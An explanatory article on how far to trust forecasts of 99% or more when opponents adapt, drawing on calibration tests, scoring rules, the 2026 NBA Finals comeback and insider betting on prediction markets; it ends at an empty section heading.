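# How Far to Trust Near-Certain Predictions When Opponents Adapt

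## What a near-certain probability claims and how it is tested

A probability forecast gives the chance of an uncertain event, such as rain tomorrow, a home win or a fraudulent card payment, as a number between 0 and 1. Meteorologists have issued such forecasts for decades and developed many of the methods for checking them. Computer models now also produce them in sport, finance and security. Near-certain forecasts here are those with a stated probability of 99% or more, or of 1% or less.

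An adaptive opponent is a person or program that responds to a model or its outputs by changing its behaviour to its own advantage. A gambler, a fraudster or an opposing player may do this, whereas rain does not react to a forecast. How far to trust a near-certain probability when such an opponent is present depends first on what the probability means and what evidence could support it.

### Calibration

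A single forecast of 99% is almost impossible to refute. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can reply that about one such forecast in a hundred was expected to fail. The claim can be tested only over many forecasts. Under the usual definition, given by the statistician A. P. Dawid in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% happen in the long run. Likewise, about 99 in 100 events given a probability of 99% should happen.

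To check this, an analyst groups past forecasts by their stated probability and counts how often the events in each group happened. The result is a reliability table. Here is an invented one:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 204 | 51% |
| 70% | 300 | 207 | 69% |
| 90% | 200 | 182 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | 97 | 97% |

Every row is within two percentage points of its target, so a reader could miss that three events failed in the last row where calibration implies one. The true failure rate may be three times what the forecaster claimed, or the extra failures may be luck, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have three or more failures in about 8% of such batches. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, also shows by simulation that even a perfect model can look overconfident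 in a small sample. Valentin therefore prefers a formal pass-or-fail test to judging whether the numbers look good, and for safety-critical uses prefers a test that rejects only overconfidence.

Real tables look much like the invented one. *EGT* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether a robot will complete a planned path, and tests it on 650 simulated runs. Where the system gave a probability of 1.00, the robot succeeded 99.18% of the time. Where it gave low probabilities, it was too pessimistic, predicting 6.6% on average against an observed 21.3%. Predictions can be far less accurate than this even without an opponent. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a language model that runs on the user's own device. Across 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and barely varied between answers, but 67.9% of the answers were both confident and wrong.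 A near-certain prediction deserves no trust without a good test record, so the interesting cases are the ones where the record is good.

Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. As Dawid points out, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts do not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Forecasters use the word sharpness for the tendency to give probabilities near 0 or 1. It is easy to be sharp without being calibrated. The computer scientist Aaron Roth (2025), in *Learning Algorithms From Game Theory*, imagines a "yesterday weatherman" who announces 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. Over a year, this forecaster's average probability matches the overall frequency of rain almost exactly. A reliability table exposes the poor calibration, because every change from wet to dry is a failed forecast of 100% and every change from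 dry to wet is a failed forecast of 0%.

### The Brier score and the log score

A reliability table needs many forecasts in each row. A scoring rule instead scores each forecast once the outcome is known, and the analyst averages the scores. Two scoring rules are the most widely used.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

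| Stated probability | Brier score if wrong | Log score if wrong | Brier score if right | Log score if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so the penalty for a wrong forecast at 99.9% is less than 2% larger than at 99%. The log score has no upper limit. Each additional nine in the stated probability adds about 2.3 to the penalty for a wrong forecast, and a wrong forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty. The robot-path system would receive an infinite log score for its forecasts of 1.00 because some of those runs failed, but its Brier score for the same group would be only 0.008.

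Both scores are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose the event really has probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

and the right-hand side is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggeration does not pay. Brier warned that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". The algebra does, however, hold *q* still while *p* varies. If announcing *p* changes *q*, the guarantee lapses, and a forecaster may score better by making the event more predictable than by describing it honestly.

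Proper rules can still differ greatly in how hard they penalize the same mistake. For events that happen 97% of the time, an honest forecaster who states 97% has an expected Brier score of 0.0291, and one who states 99.9% has 0.0299, a difference too small to notice in practice. Their expected log scores are 0.135 and 0.208, a difference of more than half. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain why in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Any proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted average over decisions, each with its own threshold *q* at which the forecast becomes worth acting on. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights them by 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at a threshold of 99%. The log score is therefore better for near-certain forecasts, provided the analyst can accept an infinite penalty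 when a forecast made with 100% certainty is wrong.

A good average score is weak evidence about the 99% row. The average Brier score equals the variability of the events, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, applied this breakdown to almost 13 million American rain forecasts. In the National Weather Service's forecasts, the credit was about ten times as large as the miscalibration penalty. A forecaster can therefore earn a respectable score through skill in the middle of the range even if their near-certain forecasts are badly miscalibrated.

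Expected calibration error, the usual summary of a reliability table, has a similar weakness. It averages the gaps between stated and observed frequencies, weighting each row by the number of forecasts in it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 language models, uses the Brier score as its main measure partly because expected calibration error depends on how the analyst divides forecasts into rows. The weighting matters more here. If 1% of a model's forecasts are at 99%, and only 80% of those come true, that 19-point gap adds only about 0.002 to the total.

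### How many cases it takes to check 99%

Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to each event in a series, and all of them happen. How many events must the series include to support that probability?

If the true failure rate is *f* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level, the largest failure rate compatible with the record makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. By this rule, 30 such operations in a row are compatible with a complication rate of up to about 10%.

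It takes about 300 cases without a failure to support forecasts of 99%, and about 3,000 to support forecasts of 99.9%. These figures understate the difficulty, because a forecaster whose true success rate is exactly 99% will get through 300 cases without a failure only about one time in twenty. A single failure raises the number needed for 99% to roughly 470.

The limit is an upper bound, but it is easily misused as an estimate. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees 300 clean cases should put the chance of failure in the next case at 1/302, or 0.33%. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such "noninformative" assumptions can lead to conflicting recommendations, and that using the cautious 95% bound in later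 decisions may backfire. They prefer that the analyst use whatever else is known about the case. The advice is sound, but it implies that a short clean record is not enough on its own to establish the failure rate.

The other weak point is the assumption that forecasts are independent. Three hundred correct forecasts from one dry month in one valley provide much less evidence than 300 separate tests. Bickel and colleagues made this assumption when they drew their error bands, and said plainly that it was false. Allowing for the dependence would have widened the bands by an amount they could not determine.

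Near-certain forecasts may also be scarce even in very large records. *What's the chance of rain?* tabulates 210,545 forecasts by The Weather Channel for the western United States. In its warm-season table, rain followed 91% of the one-day-ahead forecasts of 90%. The cell for 100% is empty at every lead time from one to nine days, and the cell for 90% is empty from two days onward. Analysts often merge sparse rows. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) combines 101 narrow groups into wider ones, each spanning up to ten percentage points. That is reasonable for drawing a curve, but a group that wide can include forecasts of both 91% and 99%, and the curve then can't show how reliable the 99% forecasts are.

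### An average over a population

Even if a model passes all of these tests, with thousands of independent cases and 99% predictions that come true 99% of the time, the result is still an average over the cases in the test. Valentin notes that the strongest form of calibration, in which every forecast matches the true chance for that case, cannot be tested with a finite sample.

The groups of cases that make up an average can differ widely. On Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on real events, traders often read a price of 75 cents on the dollar as a 75% chance. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) estimates that contracts at that price paid out 88.6% of the time in politics and 69.1% in weather. Similarly, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) cites findings that weather forecasts can be well calibrated overall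 but badly calibrated for extremes. Nobody arranged these gaps, but they become dangerous when someone else decides which group the next case comes from.

An outsider who chooses which cases reach a model can make its near-certain predictions much less reliable. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 cases a 99% chance of success, and 100 of them will fail. The outsider can recognise half of the failures in advance and mistakes one in a hundred of the good cases for a failure. If the outsider sends on only the suspicious cases, the model receives 50 failures and 99 successes, so its 99% predictions come true only 66% of the time. The model has not changed, and its test record is still accurate for the full 10,000 cases.

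Under Dawid's main theorem, a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be calibrated on any long series of test cases, provided that whoever selects the cases picks each one before its outcome occurs and uses only information the forecaster also has. The result fails if cases are picked by outcome, since someone testing rain forecasts could select only the dry days. The theorem also does not cover cases picked using information the forecaster lacks, which opponents tend to have.

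Calibration depends on both the forecaster and its surroundings. Lu (2026) builds a formal account on this point in *One Probability, Two Roles*, arguing that a claim of calibration is incomplete until it specifies what stays fixed when the forecasts repeat. The simplest choice is to hold fixed the whole process that generates cases. In this static setting, new cases arise in the same way as the test cases, whatever the model's output, so a good record carries over. In other settings, whether it carries over depends on how other people respond.

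### Four ways in which others respond

| Response | Everyday example | Effect on a well-tested 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Their usual responses are already in the data | A rival shop answers every sale with a sale of its own, as it did in the years behind the forecast | The figure can hold while the habit lasts |
| They choose which cases reach the model | People who know that they are ill are the keenest to buy health insurance | The figure holds for everyone and fails for those who turn up |
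| They search for the model's errors | A student rewords a copied essay until the plagiarism checker passes it | Errors that were rare in testing become common |
| The outcome depends on the announced forecast | A radio warning of a jam on the bridge sends drivers to the tunnel, and the bridge stays clear | The chance of the event moves after publication |

A clever opponent is therefore not by itself a reason to distrust a forecast. If rivals react as they always have, the test record already includes their reactions, and the setting can remain static. There is more reason for distrust when their reaction is new or depends on the model.

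An opponent's access to information matters as much as its goals. Choosing cases takes some knowledge that the model lacks, but no access to the model's workings. Searching for errors usually takes repeated tries or a copy of the model to practise on. People can change the outcome only if they hear the forecast in time to act, but they need not be hostile. The drivers who avoid the bridge, for example, only want to get home. Mathematicians have proved that an opponent who sees each forecast before fixing the outcome can defeat any forecaster that follows a predictable rule. In practice opponents are seldom that powerful, so anyone who relies on the 99% has to judge how much to lower it, and a test record from a static setting does not show how much.

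## A 99.6% win probability that failed in the 2026 NBA Finals

During every game in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, the sports network ESPN publishes a running estimate of each team's chance of winning. The estimate changes with each score, foul and change of possession. On 10 June 2026, it reached 99.6% for a team that lost. The San Antonio Spurs were visiting the New York Knicks for the fourth game of the NBA Finals, the best-of-seven series that decides the championship.

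San Antonio led 41–22 after the first of four 12-minute quarters and 76–49 at half-time. The lead reached 29 points twice, at 71–42 late in the second quarter and 81–52 early in the third, according to the play-by-play in Basketball Reference's *2026 NBA Finals Game 4* (2026). New York cut the lead to 15 by the end of the third quarter, and San Antonio rebuilt it to 20. From there New York outscored San Antonio 32–11. It took its first lead with 1:22 left, lost it, and won 107–106 when forward OG Anunoby tipped in a missed shot with 1.2 seconds to play. According to AP's *Knicks rally from 29 points down and beat Spurs* (2026), no team had come back from more than 24 points down in a Finals game since detailed records began in 1997.

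Accounts differ on when the 99.6% win probability appeared. FanSided, a sports site, places it at 81–52, with more than 21 minutes left. Two ESPN articles, *NBA Finals Game 4* (Kram, 2026) and *Knicks' historic Game 4 comeback* (Gharib, 2026), place it at 95–75 with 9:33 left, a score and time that match the play-by-play. The later time is better to use because ESPN runs the model and FanSided cites no source.

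FlowingData (2026) reports that a second model, from the analytics site Inpredictable, also gave New York less than a 1% chance of winning with nine minutes left. Reynolds (2026), in *The NBA Finals have been close*, found that teams leading by 29 or more at any point had won 99.7% of their games over the previous 30 seasons (4,088 wins and 13 losses). That rate somewhat overstates how safe San Antonio was at 81–52, because it includes teams that first went 29 ahead in the closing minutes.

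### How analysts fit win-probability models

The simplest approach is a formula. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, describe one that the statistician Hal Stern published in 1994. It treats the score difference as a random walk, so that the home team's chance of winning when it leads by *l* points after a fraction *t* of the game is

Φ( (*l* + (1 − *t*)*μ*) / √((1 − *t*)*σ*²) ).

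Here *μ* is the home team's expected margin over a full game, *σ* is the standard deviation of that margin, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For evenly matched teams with no home advantage (*μ* = 0), a 20-point lead with 9:33 left gives a 99.6% chance of winning if *σ* is 17 points. In sports that divide into separate events, such as baseball, analysts can instead estimate the chance of each event and simulate the rest of the game many times.

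Most current models learn directly from past games. The usual starting point is logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of facts about the game to the logarithm of the odds of winning. Yeh, Rice and Dubin (2020), in *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction*, used

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *β*₀(*t*) + *β*₁(*t*) × strength + *β*₂(*t*) × score difference,

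where strength is the home team's pre-game chance. They fitted the weights separately at each moment *t*, because a ten-point lead means more late in a game than early. Inpredictable's *NBA In-Game Win Probability* (2013) describes a model built on score difference, time remaining and possession, using games back to 2004. American football needs more inputs. Pelechrinis (2017), in *iWinRNFL*, used ten variables and seven seasons from the NFL, the professional league, and the model picked the eventual winner 75% of the time, against 63% for a pre-game forecast.

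The smoothing that regression provides matters most for rare situations. In the data behind *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (2016), home teams that trailed by 18 points after five minutes had won every time, so the raw frequencies give a team losing badly a 100% chance of victory. Estimating the probability for an extreme score requires data from less extreme scores, and the result depends on how much weight those data get.

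ESPN keeps its method largely private. The pre-game probability comes from a team rating that ESPN says accounts for travel, rest and pre-season expectations. ESPN has not disclosed which past seasons it uses to train the in-game model, according to NBA Comeback Dashboard's *Methodology and Forming the Plot Trend Lines*. Yeh and colleagues tested the published forecasts on 1,213 games from the 2018–19 season and found that they were generally well calibrated, though not significantly better than the two-variable regression above.

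That is a good record, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of 99.6% forecasts. Yeh and colleagues sorted the forecasts at each moment into groups of equal size. With ten groups, each would hold about 121 games. By the 3/*n* rule, even a group with no upsets would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2.5%.

### Whether one upset proves anything

In Super Bowl LI, the NFL championship game played nine years earlier, the Atlanta Falcons led the New England Patriots 28–3 in the third quarter. ESPN gave Atlanta a 99.7% chance of winning, but New England won. Some people took the result as proof that win-probability models are useless. Inpredictable's *Judging Win Probability Models* (2018) gives the standard defence, that a 99.7% forecast should occasionally fail.

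The defence is right about a single game, though not quite for the usual reason. One upset can be real evidence. Suppose that teams ESPN rates at 99.6% actually win either 99.6% or 98% of the time. An upset is five times as likely if the true figure is 98%, so someone who had chosen this game in advance as a test should have multiplied the odds in favour of 98% by five. But nobody chose it in advance. People discuss Game 4 because of how it ended, and in a season of more than 1,200 games at least one such collapse is almost certain, whichever figure is right.

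The same defence works for any number of upsets, though, if people consider them one at a time. A critic needs to compare the number of collapses that happen with the number a good model would predict.

### How often a calibrated forecast should collapse

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) worked out that number in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*. They considered the eventual loser's peak, the highest win probability the losing team had at any point in the game. Their result assumes only that the forecast is calibrated at every moment, given the information available, and that it moves without jumps.

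A forecast that is calibrated at every moment can't drift predictably. If a forecaster says 70% but expects to say 75% on average five minutes later, the forecast should already be 75%. So the forecast's expected future value always equals its present value, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale.

1. Let team A start with a win probability of *p*₀, and pick a level *x* above it, such as 99.6%. An observer watches until A's probability first reaches *x*, or until the end if it never does. Because there is no drift, the average value at the moment the observer stops is still *p*₀.
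2. If A's probability reached *x*, the observer stopped at exactly *x*. If it never did, A must have lost, since a winner's probability has to pass through *x* on its way to 1, and the final value is 0. So *p*₀ = *x* × P(A reaches *x*), which gives P(A reaches *x*) = *p*₀/*x*.
3. A wins with probability *p*₀, and every one of those wins passes through *x*. Subtracting them leaves the games in which A reaches *x* and then loses: *p*₀/*x* − *p*₀, or *p*₀(1/*x* − 1).
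4. Team B starts at 1 − *p*₀, so by the same argument it reaches *x* and loses with probability (1 − *p*₀)(1/*x* − 1). Only one team can lose, so the two chances add, and *p*₀ drops out:

P(the loser's peak is at least *x*) = 1/*x* − 1.

The formula holds for any *x* at or above the favourite's starting chance of winning, because the favourite begins the game above any lower *x*. For a regular NBA season of 1,230 games, the formula implies the following.

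| Loser's peak | Share of games | Games per season |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 11.1% | 137 |
| 99% or more | 1.01% | 12 |
| 99.6% or more | 0.40% | 5 |
| 99.9% or more | 0.10% | 1 |

A perfectly calibrated feed should therefore produce about five collapses like San Antonio's every season. The Finals last at most seven games, so one should happen there no more than about once every 35 years on average, which is part of why this one drew so much attention.

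When a team that started with a 75% win probability loses, the same reasoning gives a one-in-three chance that its probability reached at least 90% at some point. A fan who remembers only the painful defeats will therefore remember many blown leads, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

Real feeds can jump, as when a three-point shot moves a forecast from 98.8% to 99.3% without passing through 99%. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner proved that jumps can only make collapses rarer than the formula states, so for a real feed 1/*x* − 1 is an upper limit on how often they happen. Jumps could therefore explain why a feed has fewer collapses than the formula gives, but not why it has more.

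### What ESPN's record shows

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner then applied the benchmark to ESPN's forecasts for regular-season games from 2018 to 2024. For each game, they calculated how often a calibrated forecast would produce a peak at least as high as the losing team's peak win probability. The peaks in the table below correspond to frequencies of 10%, 5% and 1%, except in games where the favourite started higher.

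| Loser's peak | Expected at most | NFL (1,832 games) | NBA (8,261 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.9% or more | 10% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| 95.2% or more | 5% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 99.0% or more | 1% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

They also ran an overall test based on the largest excess of extreme peaks at any level. The NFL feed passed (*p* = 0.42) and the NBA feed failed (*p* < 0.0001).

For near-certain forecasts, the bottom row matters more than the overall test. In the NBA, losing teams reached 99% in roughly 165 games, about twice the expected 83. Every winning team also reaches 99%, if only at the final buzzer, so about 2% of the teams that reached 99% lost. The feed's "99%" therefore meant about a 98% chance of winning, or slightly less for teams that reached it well before the end.

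The NFL passed the overall test, but that test could not have detected the excess of 0.7 percentage points in the last row. With 1,832 games, it registers a failure only when the gap at some level exceeds about 2.9 points. The excess leaves about 31 games in that row, where a calibrated feed would have at most 18 on average, and luck would produce a count that high only about 0.4% of the time. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner call this tail "mildly elevated". Singling out one row after seeing the results exaggerates its significance, but the row still gives some reason to doubt the NFL's 99%. The NBA's failure comes mostly from lower peaks. Its largest gap was 9.6 points, and the rows above show that a gap of that size can only lie among peaks below about 91%.

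Pipping-Gamón and Wyner say the NBA pattern fits a model that is overconfident or reacts too strongly to each score. They add that it could also come from the model lacking relevant information, from changes in the game since the seasons it learned from, or from rounding, smoothing and delays in the published series. There is little independent evidence of overreaction. Inpredictable argued in 2018 that ESPN's NBA model reacted too strongly to early leads, but withdrew the claim after finding a wrong value in its chart.

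### How precise the number can be

Part of the excess may arise because the data provide little information about extreme situations. A season of play-by-play records is large, with more than 450 events in a typical game, but the events within a game are not independent because they all share one result.

Brill and colleagues measured how much information is lost when every play in a game shares one result. They invented a sport, "random walk football", whose true probabilities they could calculate exactly. The ball starts in the middle of a tiny field and moves one step left or right with equal chance on each of 56 plays. Reaching either end scores a point, and a coin flip settles ties. They simulated 4,101 games, the size of a real dataset covering 16 NFL seasons, and trained a standard machine-learning model on every play. The model was only as accurate as one trained on 2,291 games' worth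 of plays that each had a separate result, so the effective sample size was 56% of the nominal total.

Brill and colleagues then asked how wide a margin of error each estimate needed. The usual method resamples the data many times, refits the model each time and takes the middle 90% of the estimates. When they resampled individual plays, the intervals contained the true probability only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games, and then plays within them, raised this to 76%. To reach 90%, they had to widen the intervals to an average of 6.3 percentage points. They could tune the width only because they knew the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real games. They expect the problem to be worse in real football, which is far more complicated.

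A 6.3-point average doesn't carry over directly to a forecast of 99.6%, because the true probability can't be more than 0.4 points higher. Overestimates matter more, even small ones. If the true probability is 98.5%, the forecast is only 1.1 points too high, but upsets are almost four times as common as it implies. Respectable models can disagree by far more than 1.1 points. In a December 2017 game, Houston had the ball and a three-point lead with 1:13 left. Inpredictable's model gave Houston a 95.5% chance of winning and ESPN's gave 83%, although the two had almost the same average Brier score that season (0.162 and 0.166). Inpredictable suspected that the true probability was somewhere in between.

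### What adaptation adds

New York adapted. Kram reports that the coach, Mike Brown, told the players at half-time to aim to start the fourth quarter 15 to 17 points down. With 9:46 left, Brown paired the reserve guard Jose Alvarado with the team's star, Jalen Brunson. Both are small, and Brown had not played them together in the playoffs before that night. According to CBS Sports, New York outscored San Antonio by 21 points while the two were on court together.

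All of this was a response to the score, and New York would have done the same if ESPN had published no win probability. Trailing teams have long tried unusual line-ups and quick three-point shots, while leading teams have run down the clock. The models are trained on games full of such behaviour, so their comeback probabilities already reflect it. A model without line-up data averages over the line-up experiments that worked and those that didn't.

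San Antonio's play does not need a special explanation either. The team made 8 of its 39 shots after half-time. Kram cites tracking data in which the quality of those shots was San Antonio's worst in any half that season, but adds that the team was still unlucky to miss so many, about as unlucky as it had been lucky before half-time. With 12 seconds left and a one-point lead, the guard De'Aaron Fox tried a lay-up instead of holding the ball and waiting for a foul, and Anunoby blocked it. Leading teams have also failed to play safe in past games.

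Past seasons are a poorer guide if the sport has changed, and there are signs that it has. Teams that had trailed by 20 or more points won 38 regular-season games in 2023–24, up from 30 the season before and eight in 2008–09 (Newsday, 2024). The usual explanation is three-point shooting, which lets a team close a gap in fewer possessions. NBA Comeback Dashboard's *20 is the New 18* quotes the coach Steve Kerr on the faster pace of early three-pointers and the view that "20 is the old 12", though its title suggests a much smaller change.

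Raw counts of comebacks exaggerate the shift because big leads have become more common too, as theScore's *NBA playoff betting* notes. By Reynolds's figures, teams had led by 29 or more in 249 games in the 2025–26 season before Game 4, compared with an average of about 137 a season over 30 years. All 249 teams won, but at the long-run failure rate that would happen about 45% of the time, so it doesn't show that such leads are as safe as ever. Statitudes found that teams overcame double-digit half-time deficits in 2.46% of all playoff games before the three-point line arrived and 3.71% afterwards, but those percentages don't account for how often such deficits occurred. Twenty-point leads would have to be nearly five times as common as in 2008–09 to explain the whole rise in comebacks. That seems unlikely, so more frequent leads probably explain only part of the rise.

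Even a modest change in playing style could matter a lot when the win probability is 99.6%. More three-point shooting makes scores swing more widely, which means a larger *σ* in Stern's formula.

| *σ* over a full game | Trailing by 20 with 9:33 left | Leading by 5 at half-time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.14% | 68% |
| 17 points | 0.42% | 66% |
| 19 points | 0.91% | 65% |

Raising *σ* from 15 to 17 lowers the chance of winning with a small half-time lead by two percentage points, a change few calibration checks would detect, but it triples the chance of a comeback like New York's. A model fitted to less variable seasons could therefore remain accurate for close games while its near-certain forecasts became badly overconfident.

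Dropping the old seasons would remedy this, but it would leave much less data. When Brill and colleagues halved their simulated dataset to 2,050 games, the effective sample size fell by more than 70%, from 2,291 to 645. Modellers have to choose between including old games that may be misleading and using only recent games, which are too few to estimate the probability of a rare event precisely.

Coaches could also change the game by using the models. Brill and colleagues note that win-probability estimates underlie published advice on fourth downs in American football, when a team must choose between kicking and risking one more play. If trailing teams follow that advice and take better risks than past teams did, they will come back more often than past games imply. Leading teams can use the same advice to protect their leads, so the net effect could be more comebacks or fewer, and none of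 the tests of ESPN's feed measures that effect separately. There is no sign that either coach in Game 4 of the NBA Finals consulted a win-probability model.

A basketball team doesn't adapt its play to defeat the forecast. It can make a 99.6% forecast for the other side fail only by winning, which it was already trying to do. A gambler betting against the feed, however, can skip every game in which the forecast looks right.

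## Prediction markets where the other side chooses whether to bet

Prediction markets let gamblers choose whether to bet on thousands of questions. On Kalshi and Polymarket, a "Yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "No" share does the reverse. People therefore read a Yes price of 99 cents as a 99% chance. But whoever buys Yes at 99 cents is trading with someone who preferred the opposite position.

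In economics, adverse selection is the tendency of better-informed parties to deal with you mainly when you are wrong. Because of this, an offer to bet against a 99% forecast is evidence against the forecast, even if the person making the offer gives no reasons.

### What an offer to bet reveals

Suppose a forecaster correctly puts an event at 99% on the information available. Of the people who might trade, 5% know the outcome and will bet against the event only if it won't happen. Among the other 95%, one in a hundred would bet against it on a hunch or for the long odds. The forecaster meets one of these people at random, and that person offers to bet against the event.

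In a million such meetings, the event will fail in 10,000. The trader is informed in 500 of those and bets against it. In the other 9,500 the trader is uninformed, and 95 of them also bet against it, for a total of 595 bets. In the 990,000 meetings where the event will happen, the informed traders stay out, but 9,405 of the 940,500 uninformed ones bet against it. That makes 10,000 bets in all, and the event fails in 595 of them. So when a trader bets against the event, its chance of failure rises from 1% to 5.95%.

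In general, if *f* is the original chance of failure, *m* the informed share and *u* the fraction of uninformed people who bet against the event regardless,

P(fails | someone bets against it) = *f*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*u*) / (*fm* + (1 − *m*)*u*).

For an event first put at 99%, the chance of failure after one such bet is as follows.

| Informed share | 0.1% of the uninformed bet against | 1% bet against | 10% bet against |
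|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 35.1% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 71.7% | 20.8% | 3.4% |

How much an offer to bet against an event should lower a forecast depends on the number of informed bettors relative to the number who bet for other reasons. If hardly anyone would bet against the event without knowing something, a single offer should lower a 99% forecast substantially, but the same offer in a crowd of habitual gamblers should barely change it. The formula is hard to use mainly because nobody observes either number directly.

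If a second independent trader bets on the same side, the chance of failure rises to 28%, and a third raises it to 71%. Three bets from one person don't raise it as much, because they aren't independent.

### How a dealer sets prices

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, built a theory of prices on this reasoning. In their model, a dealer must quote the next customer both a bid, at which the dealer will buy, and an ask, at which the dealer will sell. Some customers know more than the dealer, who can't tell which ones. Competition keeps the dealer's expected profit at zero, so each price must equal the expected value of the contract given that a customer has accepted that price. The dealer therefore has to work out in advance what each trade would reveal.

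In the example above, a customer who sells a Yes share to the dealer is betting against the event. The share is then worth 94.05 cents, so that is the dealer's bid. For the ask, suppose that informed customers buy when the event is going to happen and that 1% of the uninformed buy regardless. A purchase then raises the probability to 99.84%, so a dealer whose own estimate is 99% should buy at 94.05 cents and sell at 99.84. The dealer in this model has no costs and is indifferent to risk, so the gap comes entirely from informed customers. The bid is further from 99 cents than the ask is because bad news can lower a 99% estimate much more than good news can raise it.

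The dealer still loses money to informed customers, but a wider gap between bid and ask prices lets dealers recover those losses from the uninformed (Glosten and Harris, 1988, *Components of the bid/ask spread*). After each trade the dealer sets new quotes from the updated estimate, so the price comes to reflect private knowledge. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price Trade Size and Information in Securities Markets*, added order size as further evidence, since a trader who knows the answer has reason to bet heavily.

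Someone who bets at a model's published 99% without taking any of these steps pays 99 cents for shares that are worth 94.05 cents once someone agrees to sell them. They lose about 5 cents per share, even though the model was right about the event on average.

### A bet at near-zero odds

In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over Polymarket bets on "Year in Search", Google's annual list of the top trending searches. According to the office's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo looked at confidential internal data, then risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

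According to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), Spagnuolo allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when Google's internal figures changed. So even an insider may not know the final answer, unlike the informed traders in the worked example.

On 27 November, about three hours after opening the data, Spagnuolo allegedly bet that d4vd would finish in the top five, at an average implied probability of about 18%, and that d4vd would come first, at close to 0%. *Corporate Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* (Le Riche, Randall and Sznajder, 2026) reports these prices from the criminal complaint. The first stakes were only $381.12 and $5, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Employee Allegedly Made $1.2M Betting on D4vd*. Far more money went on bets against better-known names. *A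 Google engineer is facing federal charges* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a stake of $937,688 that Bianca Censori, the wife of the rapper Kanye West, would not come first.

*The Data Behind the Google Polymarket Insider*, a blog analysis by Smith, reconstructs the account's whole history from Polymarket's trades, which are recorded on a public blockchain. The account bet about $10,600 that d4vd would come first and received about $205,000. It paid an average of roughly 5 cents a share, so most of the shares must have cost more than the first ones. The account won 22 of its 23 bets on Google's rankings, but lost money overall in its other 69 markets, on subjects such as cryptocurrency, sport and elections.

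The contrast matters for the formula because it shows that the same trader can be among the informed 5% on one question and the uninformed 95% on the next. The informed share is likely to be highest when someone already has the answer on file, as with a company's unpublished rankings, and close to zero for tomorrow's weather. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the tool Spagnuolo used was open to all employees, so many people could have looked up the answer.

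The prosecutors' account remains an allegation, though Google has confirmed that the employee viewed the material and has called betting on it a serious breach of policy. In September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. According to a Wired report reposted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they did not flatly deny that he used internal information, but argued that the bets were ordinary gambling outside US commodities law, that US authorities had no power over a foreigner on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. None of these arguments changes the fact that d4vd came first after traders had priced the chance of that at almost nothing.

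### How often extreme prices pay out

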